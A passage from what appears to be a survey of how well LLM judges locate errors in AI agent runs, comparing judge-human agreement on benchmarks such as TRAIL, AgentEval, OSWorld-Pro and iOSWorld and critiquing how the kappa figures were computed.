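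Rahman and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No judge found more than 26.8 per cent of first mistakes in the software runs or 32.3 per cent in the terminal runs. A version of Gemini 3 Flash led on *AgentProcessBench* with 65.8 per cent.

The runs in Traverse are several times longer, and its location score covers only failed runs, whereas *AgentProcessBench* also gives credit for recognising a run with no errors. The gap between the two datasets therefore does not mean that judges have become worse. But people did much better than the judges on Traverse. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Chance agreement is low with so many steps to choose from, so they probably chose the same step in roughly three-quarters of cases.

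First-error scoring, which asks a judge for the first mistake, makes little sense when a failure builds up gradually with no single turning point. This was the case in about 43 per cent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed.

Rahman and colleagues trained a judge model with 4 billion parameters on human step labels. It located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose judges, even on biological data analysis, which was not in its training data.

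*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge with a cheaper method called TIPS. The judge labels each step and predicts whether the whole run succeeded, but training rewards only the outcome prediction. TIPS raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding errors in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2, but raised first-error accuracy on *AgentProcessBench* only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

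The difference fits the theory behind TIPS. In mathematics, the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, so a judge has to check the steps to predict the outcome. Step correctness is less closely tied to the outcome in agent runs, because an agent can recover from a bad step or fail after a series of sensible ones.

Even these modest gains call for some caution, because the one from TIPS is no larger than the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model. TIPS raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.5 to 46.0 per cent, but *AgentProcessBench* had originally reported 46.0 per cent for that model without training.

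### Four questions about every step

*OSWorld-Pro*, from September 2026, covers agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. It has 305 tasks, which its creators divided into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a slide to a presentation. For each step, annotators separately labelled which subgoal the agent was targeting and that subgoal's feasibility, progress and completion. Unlike the annotators for *AgentProcessBench*, they were not allowed to use LLMs.

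The labels depend on one another, because no step can make progress on an infeasible subgoal or complete it. Wang and colleagues score a judge's answer about feasibility first, and its answer about progress counts only if the feasibility answer was right.

Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The table compares people with two OpenAI judges at their highest reasoning setting.

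| Label | Kappa between people | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, GPT-5.6 Sol | Macro-F1, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progressed | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The judges nearly match people on which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it, but they do much worse on feasibility and progress. A macro-F1 of 61.9 for feasibility is weak, since a judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46 and be right 84.7 per cent of the time. The judges again give too many positive answers. Annotators marked 15.3 per cent of cases infeasible, while Sol marked 5.1 per cent at its highest reasoning setting and 9.7 per cent with no reasoning. Sol's macro-F1 for feasibility was better without reasoning, at 67.5.

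Part of the gap may come from differences in instructions. Annotators had detailed guidelines. Under these, checking finished work does not normally count as progress, and a step unrelated to any subgoal automatically gets "no" for feasibility. In the prompt that Wang and colleagues print, the judge is asked only whether the subgoal is feasible, progressing and complete. A judge given the full guidelines might do better.

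The high scores for completion may reflect easier steps, because a judge's answer about completion counts only on steps where it got progress right. This may explain how Luna scores 52.8 on progress and 93.3 on completion.

Judges look much closer to people once their step labels are combined into a final status for each subgoal. Sol got this status right for 94.1 per cent of subgoals, compared with 95.6 per cent for people. A subgoal counts as complete if any step completed it, so a judge can be wrong about progress on many steps without affecting the result. The combined result is good enough for comparing agents, but less useful for finding the step where an agent got stuck.

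The human agreement figures compare an annotator's labels with those of an experienced reviewer, who first labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's work. The reviewer then gave feedback and sent the task back if the two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of steps. Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as agreement between two independent people, which is right if they used the annotator's labels from before the feedback. They do not specify which labels they used. If they used the revised ones, the kappas are too high, because the annotator had already seen the reviewer's objections.

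Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process a whole run with hundreds of screenshots in a single request, so these results don't cover judges from other companies.

### Locating errors in TRAIL

*TRAIL* is older and smaller, with 148 runs from web research and software repair. Annotators marked 841 errors and sorted each into one of more than 20 categories. Each error is tied to a span, which is one entry in the log, such as a call to a model or a tool.

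Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as high but do not report a kappa. They base this on a review of 63 runs, in which reviewers changed only 5.63 per cent of the spans in the software runs and 5.31 per cent in the research runs. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and people are likely to overlook more when checking someone else's work than when starting afresh. The percentages also count all spans, most of which contain no error. In the software runs, the reviewers changed about 25 spans, equivalent to about 13 per cent of the 192 spans that contain an error.

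Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found remaining inconsistencies in the human labels. In one run, an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two, although the mistake was the same. A judge that always assigned it to the model would be marked wrong on half of these steps.

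The table gives localisation accuracy, which Madvil and colleagues define as the share of the spans the judge flagged that annotators also marked. The first two rows are from the original paper and the others are from the later one.

| Judge | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.5% | Runs too long |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.6% | 0.0% |
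| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, assessing spans separately | 82.3% | 86.0% |

Newer models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had to read a whole run at once. GPT-5.4 did far better in a system that assesses each span separately and adds a few checks on the whole run. This suggests that the main difficulty is keeping track of a long log rather than recognising an error. GPT-5.4 was fairly good at naming the kinds of error in a run even when it put them in the wrong place.

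The size of the improvement is less certain. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which develops evaluation software, and they ran both their own system and the newer judges that it beat. Their definition also does not penalise a judge for missing errors, so a system that flags only obvious faults could score very well. Some of the low scores are suspicious too. By the original counts, about 39 per cent of the research spans and 19 per cent of the software spans contain an error, so flagging spans at random should give roughly those scores, but GPT-5.4 scored below both. Judges have to copy a span's long identifier exactly, so some of their failures may be copying mistakes.

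A separate audit, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), also found a judge doing worse than a crude guess. GPT-4o had to find one target step in each of 143 *TRAIL* runs. It came within two steps in 18 per cent of them but never chose the exact step. Always guessing the middle of the run was right in 10 per cent of the research runs and 3 per cent of the software runs. GPT-4o is an old model and saw only each step's name, status and attributes, but a position-based guess takes almost no computation and would be a useful baseline for newer judges too.

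Annotators also rated whole runs in *TRAIL*, and the judge whose scores correlated best with those ratings was not the best at locating errors. On the research runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall scores had a correlation of 0.738 with the human ratings, compared with 0.462 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's localisation accuracy was 20.4 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for Gemini.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 1,890 of 2,790 research runs. To avoid unclear labels, its dataset includes only 1,000 of these runs, in which the evidence for the error was in the run itself and the error's boundaries were clear. These labels should be more reliable than those in *TRAIL*, but a judge that does well on them may still struggle with the ambiguous errors that were left out.

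## Checks that developers make on their own language-model graders

Teams can seldom find a labelled dataset that matches their own agent, so most write a prompt for an LLM judge, have people score a sample of the same runs, and report how closely the two agree. The reported agreement tends to be high. Several of the kappas below exceed 0.8, whereas Likert-scale grading reached a correlation of only 0.678 in Choubey and colleagues' study. These figures need caution because kappas and correlations are not directly comparable, and because each team also chooses the sample, the rating scale, the instructions and how to treat unclear cases. Those choices can change the result as much as switching judges.

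### How AgentEval grades a dependent step

The most detailed check of this kind comes from *AgentEval*, whose developers tested it on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. The agents had the same tools and prompts as three production systems but worked on anonymised past queries.

Each step belongs to one of five types: planning, choosing a tool, filling in the tool's inputs, running the tool, or writing up the answer. GPT-4o grades the step from 1 to 5, using instructions specific to that type. For choosing a tool, 5 means the best tool available, 3 means the right kind of tool but a poor choice, and 1 means a tool that cannot do the job. The prompt also includes five graded example steps, called anchors, that cover the whole scale.

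GPT-4o compares the plan with the user's request, and each later step with the output of the steps it depends on. In the refund workflow, asking for the membership level is right only if the tool has returned "shipped". GPT-4o is given the tool's output, without which it would have to guess whether the question was right. It is not given its grades for earlier steps, so it cannot simply copy a low grade to later ones.

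A step fails if its grade falls below a threshold, which is 3 for most types of step. If any steps it depends on also failed, the program attributes the failure to the lowest-graded of them. Otherwise, it treats the step itself as the root cause. In one customer-service run, the agent chose the wrong tool at the second step, and the next three steps scored 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3. When the developers corrected the second step's output and graded the run again, those three scores rose to 4.6, 4.3 and 4.1. Across 450 test cases, the program attributed 63 per cent of failed steps to an earlier failure.

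Nine specialists, three for each workflow, gave 987 grades to steps from 150 runs, using the same scale. The judge's kappa with their majority grade was 0.84, and the average kappa between pairs of specialists was 0.79.

### What the context and the examples add

The developers then removed one part of the system at a time. People had given 195 steps a grade of 1 or 2, and the last column shows how many of those steps each version found.

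| Version | Kappa with people | Failing steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.84 | 89% |
| Without the list of failure types | 0.79 | 82% |
| Without the example grades | 0.76 | 85% |
| Without dependencies between steps | 0.71 | 67% |
| Hand-written rules instead of an LLM judge | 0.66 | 62% |

Of the changes that keep the judge, removing the dependencies does the most damage, which makes sense because the correctness of many steps depends on an earlier result. The examples help more with matching people's grades than with finding failures, presumably because they show GPT-4o how harsh a grade of 2 is meant to be. The developers found that randomly chosen examples worked less well, because most steps get high grades and a random selection includes almost no low ones.

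In one row, kappa fell by 0.05 and the system found fewer failures when the developers removed the list of failure types. This is puzzling because they say the list is used only after a step has failed, when a separate call to GPT-4o names the kind of failure, so removing it should not change any grades. That version may have differed in some other way too, in which case the other rows may not isolate a single change either.

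The sample also works out at 6.6 steps per run, which is higher than the average for any of the three workflows (3.8 to 6.1 steps). The developers do not explain the difference. If they picked longer runs for the human check, the sample would favour their design, because tracking dependencies helped more in longer runs. It raised the share of failures found by 15 percentage points in runs of up to three steps and by 28 points in runs of six or more.

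Agreement also varied with the kind of judgement. Kappa was 0.92 for whether the agent had selected the right tool and 0.76 for whether its final answer was complete. In 43 per cent of the disagreements the developers analysed, the output was partly correct, and people were usually more lenient than GPT-4o. In another 31 per cent, the specialists drew on knowledge that was not in the record of the run.

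Eighteen engineers used the system for four months from September 2025. It raised 23 alarms about new versions of their agents, and the teams classed eight as genuine, 12 as borderline and three as false. The median time to find the root cause of a failure was 22 minutes, compared with 4.2 hours before, but the earlier figure comes from engineers' recollections and the later one from system logs that may leave out the start of an investigation. The pilot suggests that the tool is useful, but it adds little evidence about agreement with human judges because nobody graded steps independently during it.

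### One set of grades, several kappas

The developers do not state which version of kappa they used, but they published the full table of grades, so it is possible to recalculate it:

| Treatment of the 987 pairs of grades | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five grades, all disagreements equal | 83.7% | 0.78 |
| Five grades, penalty proportional to the gap | 83.7% | 0.87 |
| Two groups: 1–3 and 4–5 | 94.0% | 0.87 |
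| Two groups: 1–2 and 3–5 | 96.8% | 0.90 |

The judge is the same in every row. Merging grades raises kappa here because 151 of the 161 disagreements are by a single point, and many of them disappear when neighbouring grades count as the same. A coarser scale does not always raise kappa, since it can make one label very common, but here the gain is large.

None of these figures is 0.84, which may have come from averaging the three workflows' separate kappas (0.86, 0.85 and 0.81). The uncertainty affects the main comparison. If the specialists' 0.79 is an unweighted kappa, the matching figure for the GPT-4o judge is 0.78, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. If the 0.79 gives credit for near misses, the matching figure is 0.87, so the judge's agreement with people was clearly higher.

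*AgentEval* also reports separate kappas for steps that people failed (0.76), graded 3 (0.69) and passed (0.87), to show that the many easy passes do not inflate the overall figure. The 0.69 cannot be an ordinary kappa against the majority grade, because every step in that group has a majority grade of 3, and kappa is zero when one side's grades are all the same. The raw counts are more informative. GPT-4o matched the majority grade exactly on 84 per cent of the failing steps, 77 per cent of those graded 3 and 85 per cent of the passing ones. It gave a 1 or a 2 to 176 of the 195 failing steps, so the high overall figure does not come from passes alone.

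### Agreement about the rubric

People and language-model graders agree more easily when both have detailed instructions for the task. Of the work covered in this section, *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest. Each of its benchmark's 320 tasks for office-style agents has its own scoring guide, or rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 uses the rubric to score every turn from 0 to 1 on whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used what it had found, and checked its results.

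When the task is to reconcile three sales files, an agent that reads all three in one call belongs in the top band for efficiency, and an agent that reads one file per turn belongs in the middle band. Defining the bands this specifically leaves two people little room to disagree about what counts as wasteful.

Three annotators scored 50 turns from 25 tasks with the same rubrics, after practising on five other turns. Each turn received four scores, giving 200 pairs of judge and human scores. The judge's Pearson correlation with the average human score was 0.912, and its kappa was 0.851. Agreement was highest on whether the agent pursued the right goal and lowest on whether it checked its results, where people can disagree more about how much checking is enough. The reported kappa between annotators was 0.874.

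These numbers are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. Treating the 50 turns as independent gives an interval of about 0.85 to 0.95 for the correlation. Kappa requires categories, and the average of three people's scores often falls between two of them, so the averages must have been rounded. The judge's scores need rounding too. The annotators could use only multiples of 0.2, but in the run that Wu and colleagues print, the judge gives scores such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It scores result checking at exactly 0.5 in five of the six turns. The rounding rule determines whether a 0.5 matches a human 0.4 or a human 0.6, and Wu and colleagues do not give that rule.

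The human figure may also be wrong, because Wu and colleagues report 0.874 both for the three annotators and for the five experts who wrote the first rubrics. The two groups did different work, so a mix-up seems more likely than a coincidence.

Because the judge and the annotators share a rubric, their agreement doesn't show that the rubric itself is sound. The experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 used those as examples to write the rest, which people then reviewed. If a rubric omits a necessary check, the judge and the annotators will both overlook it and still agree, as could happen with Choubey and colleagues' shared questions. A rubric may also score something an engineer doesn't care about, such as whether an agent read three files in one call or in three, and even a judge that follows it perfectly is then measuring the wrong thing for that engineer.

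*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement because its task was looser. The open model GPT-OSS-120B picked out short passages in each step and sorted them into ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, retrieval and reflection. These labels don't measure correctness, since good and bad plans are both labelled as planning. One person labelled 56 steps from eight runs in the same way. Pooled kappa between the person and the model was 0.30, and for single kinds of behaviour it ranged from −0.16 to 0.43.

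Some of the disagreement seems to come from the person and the model applying the categories differently. The person marked memory-related behaviour in 13 steps, and the model marked it in none. A practice session of the kind Wu and colleagues held might have resolved this in a few minutes. Only one person annotated the steps, so how closely two people would have agreed is unknown.

For each model and type of task, Zhao and colleagues split the runs in half and compared how much planning GPT-OSS-120B, the grader, found in each half. The split-half reliability was 0.96, but the grader's kappa with the human judge on planning was 0.22. A grader can therefore give steady results from one batch of runs to the next and still agree poorly with people.

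### When a judge looks at one step at a time

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 Mini as a judge. The agents operate apps on a simulated iPhone, and each task has about eight criteria, such as having sent a particular message. In the first method, the judge reads the whole run, with every screenshot, and then decides which criteria the agent has met. In the second, it sees one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and stated reasoning, and a criterion counts as met if the judge accepts it at any step.

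Four annotators split 128 Claude Opus 4.6 runs among themselves and marked 1,094 criteria as met or unmet. They did not label individual steps.

| | Whole-run judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, whether the task succeeded | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa, single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Unmet criteria that the judge accepted | 79 | 188 |
| Met criteria that the judge rejected | 69 | About 20 |

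(The last figure follows from the per-step judge's accuracy of 81 per cent.)

The per-step judge was too lenient because a criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it at any step. The judge accepted roughly half of the approximately 360 criteria that people considered unmet. Opus took 34 steps on an average task, so the judge had about 34 chances to wrongly accept each unmet criterion. If the probability of a wrong acceptance were only 2 per cent at each step, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in the run would be 1 − 0.98³⁴, or about 50 per cent. Under this rule, a criterion also still counts as met if the agent later undoes the work that met it.

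The result is therefore evidence against accepting a criterion based on one good screenshot, but much weaker evidence against scoring steps in general. In Madvil and colleagues' work on *TRAIL*, GPT-5.4 located errors far better when it assessed each part of a run separately. *AgentEval* also grades steps one at a time, but gives the grader the earlier results that each step depends on.

A stricter judge does not necessarily agree better with people. When Jang and colleagues used the larger GPT-5.4 to judge whole runs, its kappa with human judgments was only 0.51. It rejected 27 runs that people had passed and accepted one that they had failed. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappa, 0.79.

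Only one person annotated each run, so there is no measure of agreement between humans to compare with the 0.77. When the researchers calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator separately, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. That spread could come from differences between the annotators, differences between the runs they labeled, or chance.

### Majority votes and averages

A judge's kappa tends to be higher against a majority vote than against single annotators. In *AgentEval*, the difference is small: the judge's kappa is 0.84 against the majority vote and averages 0.82 against single specialists, with a range of 0.78 to 0.86. That average is still higher than the specialists' agreement with one another.

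The effect is larger where people agree less, as in *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, pairs of language models worked on puzzles in which each model held half of the information. A judge then labeled each conversation as a whole, rather than its individual steps, by answering four yes-or-no questions: whether every claim had a source, whether either model asked the other for a specific fact, whether the models combined both halves before deciding, and whether the second model reworked the answer before accepting it.

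Four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations. Fleiss' kappa between them ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 across the questions. The judge's kappa with their majority was between 0.67 and 0.73 on the first three questions and 0.51 on the fourth. Even the judge's lowest kappa was above 0.40, so its kappa was higher than the experts' on the question where they agreed least.

That sounds like a judge that outperforms people, but an ordinary fifth expert would also have beaten 0.40. Suppose that half of the correct answers are "yes", the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and a coin toss settles two-two ties:

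| Kappa between experts | Each expert is right | The majority is right | A fifth expert's kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 82% | 91% | 0.52 |
| 0.69 | 92% | 98% | 0.80 |

On these assumptions, a judge with a kappa of 0.51 on the most divisive question would be about as good as one more expert. On the question the experts found easiest, the judge's kappa was at most 0.73, while a fifth expert's would have been 0.80.

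Wu and colleagues conclude from the judge's 0.851 and the annotators' 0.874 that the judge performs about as well as an individual annotator. But the judge was compared with the average of three people, which is an easier comparison, and still scored slightly lower. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the average of the other two. Labels that annotators settled by discussion, as in Fan and colleagues' dataset, favour a judge in the same way.

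### What happens to unclear cases

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, split each task into subgoals written as plain sentences, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 judged several times whether the agent had achieved each subgoal, and they used the majority answer. When people checked these decisions for an agent running on GPT-5, kappa was 0.84 on airline bookings and 0.92 on everyday phone tasks.

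The human reviewers could mark a subgoal as achieved, failed or ambiguous. Chong and colleagues counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge but do not report how many there were. An invented example shows how much this could matter. A person reviews 40 subgoals and marks eight as ambiguous. On the other 32, the person and the judge agree that 22 were achieved and six failed, and they disagree on four, two in each direction. The judge calls four of the ambiguous subgoals achieved and four failed.

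| Treatment of the eight ambiguous subgoals | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Count them as agreement | 0.76 |
| Leave them out | 0.67 |
| Make the person choose, and match the judge half the time | 0.52 |

Leaving such cases out is defensible if a paper reports how many there were, but counting them as agreement is hard to justify, because they are where a developer most needs to know what the judge will do.

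For agents running on three models other than GPT-5, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The two lowest values, 0.60 and 0.71, were both for the agent running on GPT-4.1, which was also the judge model. A model may well be worse at detecting its own mistakes, but each figure comes from only nine or ten conversations. In the invented example, changing one label moves kappa by about 0.06, so much of the range could be due to chance.

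### Choosing the sample

The six checks differ in almost every respect that affects kappa:

| Study | What people labelled | Scale | Annotators | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentEval* | 987 steps from 150 runs | 1 to 5 | Nine, majority grade | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns, four scores each | 0 to 1, in fifths | Three, averaged | 0.85 | 0.87 |
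| Jang and colleagues | 1,094 criteria from 128 runs | Met or unmet | Four, one per run | 0.69 (whole run), 0.51 (per step) | None |
| Chong and colleagues | 27 to 42 subgoals in each of eight tests | Achieved, failed or ambiguous | Number not given | 0.60 to 0.94 | None |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 conversations, four questions each | Yes or no | Four, majority vote | 0.51 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
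| Zhao and colleagues | 56 steps from eight runs | Ten kinds of behaviour | One | 0.30 | None |

People labeled single steps or turns in only the first, second and last of these studies, and in the last they did not judge correctness. *AgentEval* is therefore the main evidence about grading steps, despite the questions it leaves open.

The mix of items can raise or lower measured agreement even when the judge and the annotators stay the same. In Jang and colleagues' study, the judge and the annotators agreed on all 29 criteria about taps and swipes but disagreed on 15 per cent of the 166 criteria about what the agent reported to the user. A sample with more criteria about taps and swipes would have produced a higher kappa without any improvement in the judge.

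Difficult cases do not necessarily lower agreement. About a fifth of the cases in *AgentEval* are unusual ones that the developers deliberately included, and kappa was slightly higher on these (0.87) than on typical cases (0.83). The prevalence effect may explain this, since unusual cases probably contain more failures.

A judge's agreement with people may also depend on which agent it grades. Jang and colleagues had people check 32 more runs from each of two other agents. The judge's kappa on whether the task had succeeded was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.77 for Opus. With so few runs, the interval for Gemini extends from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the drop may be partly chance. The researchers add that these annotators had not done the joint preparation that preceded the original check. Even so, a team that moves its agent to a new model would be wise to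 have people label a fresh sample before relying on the old kappa.
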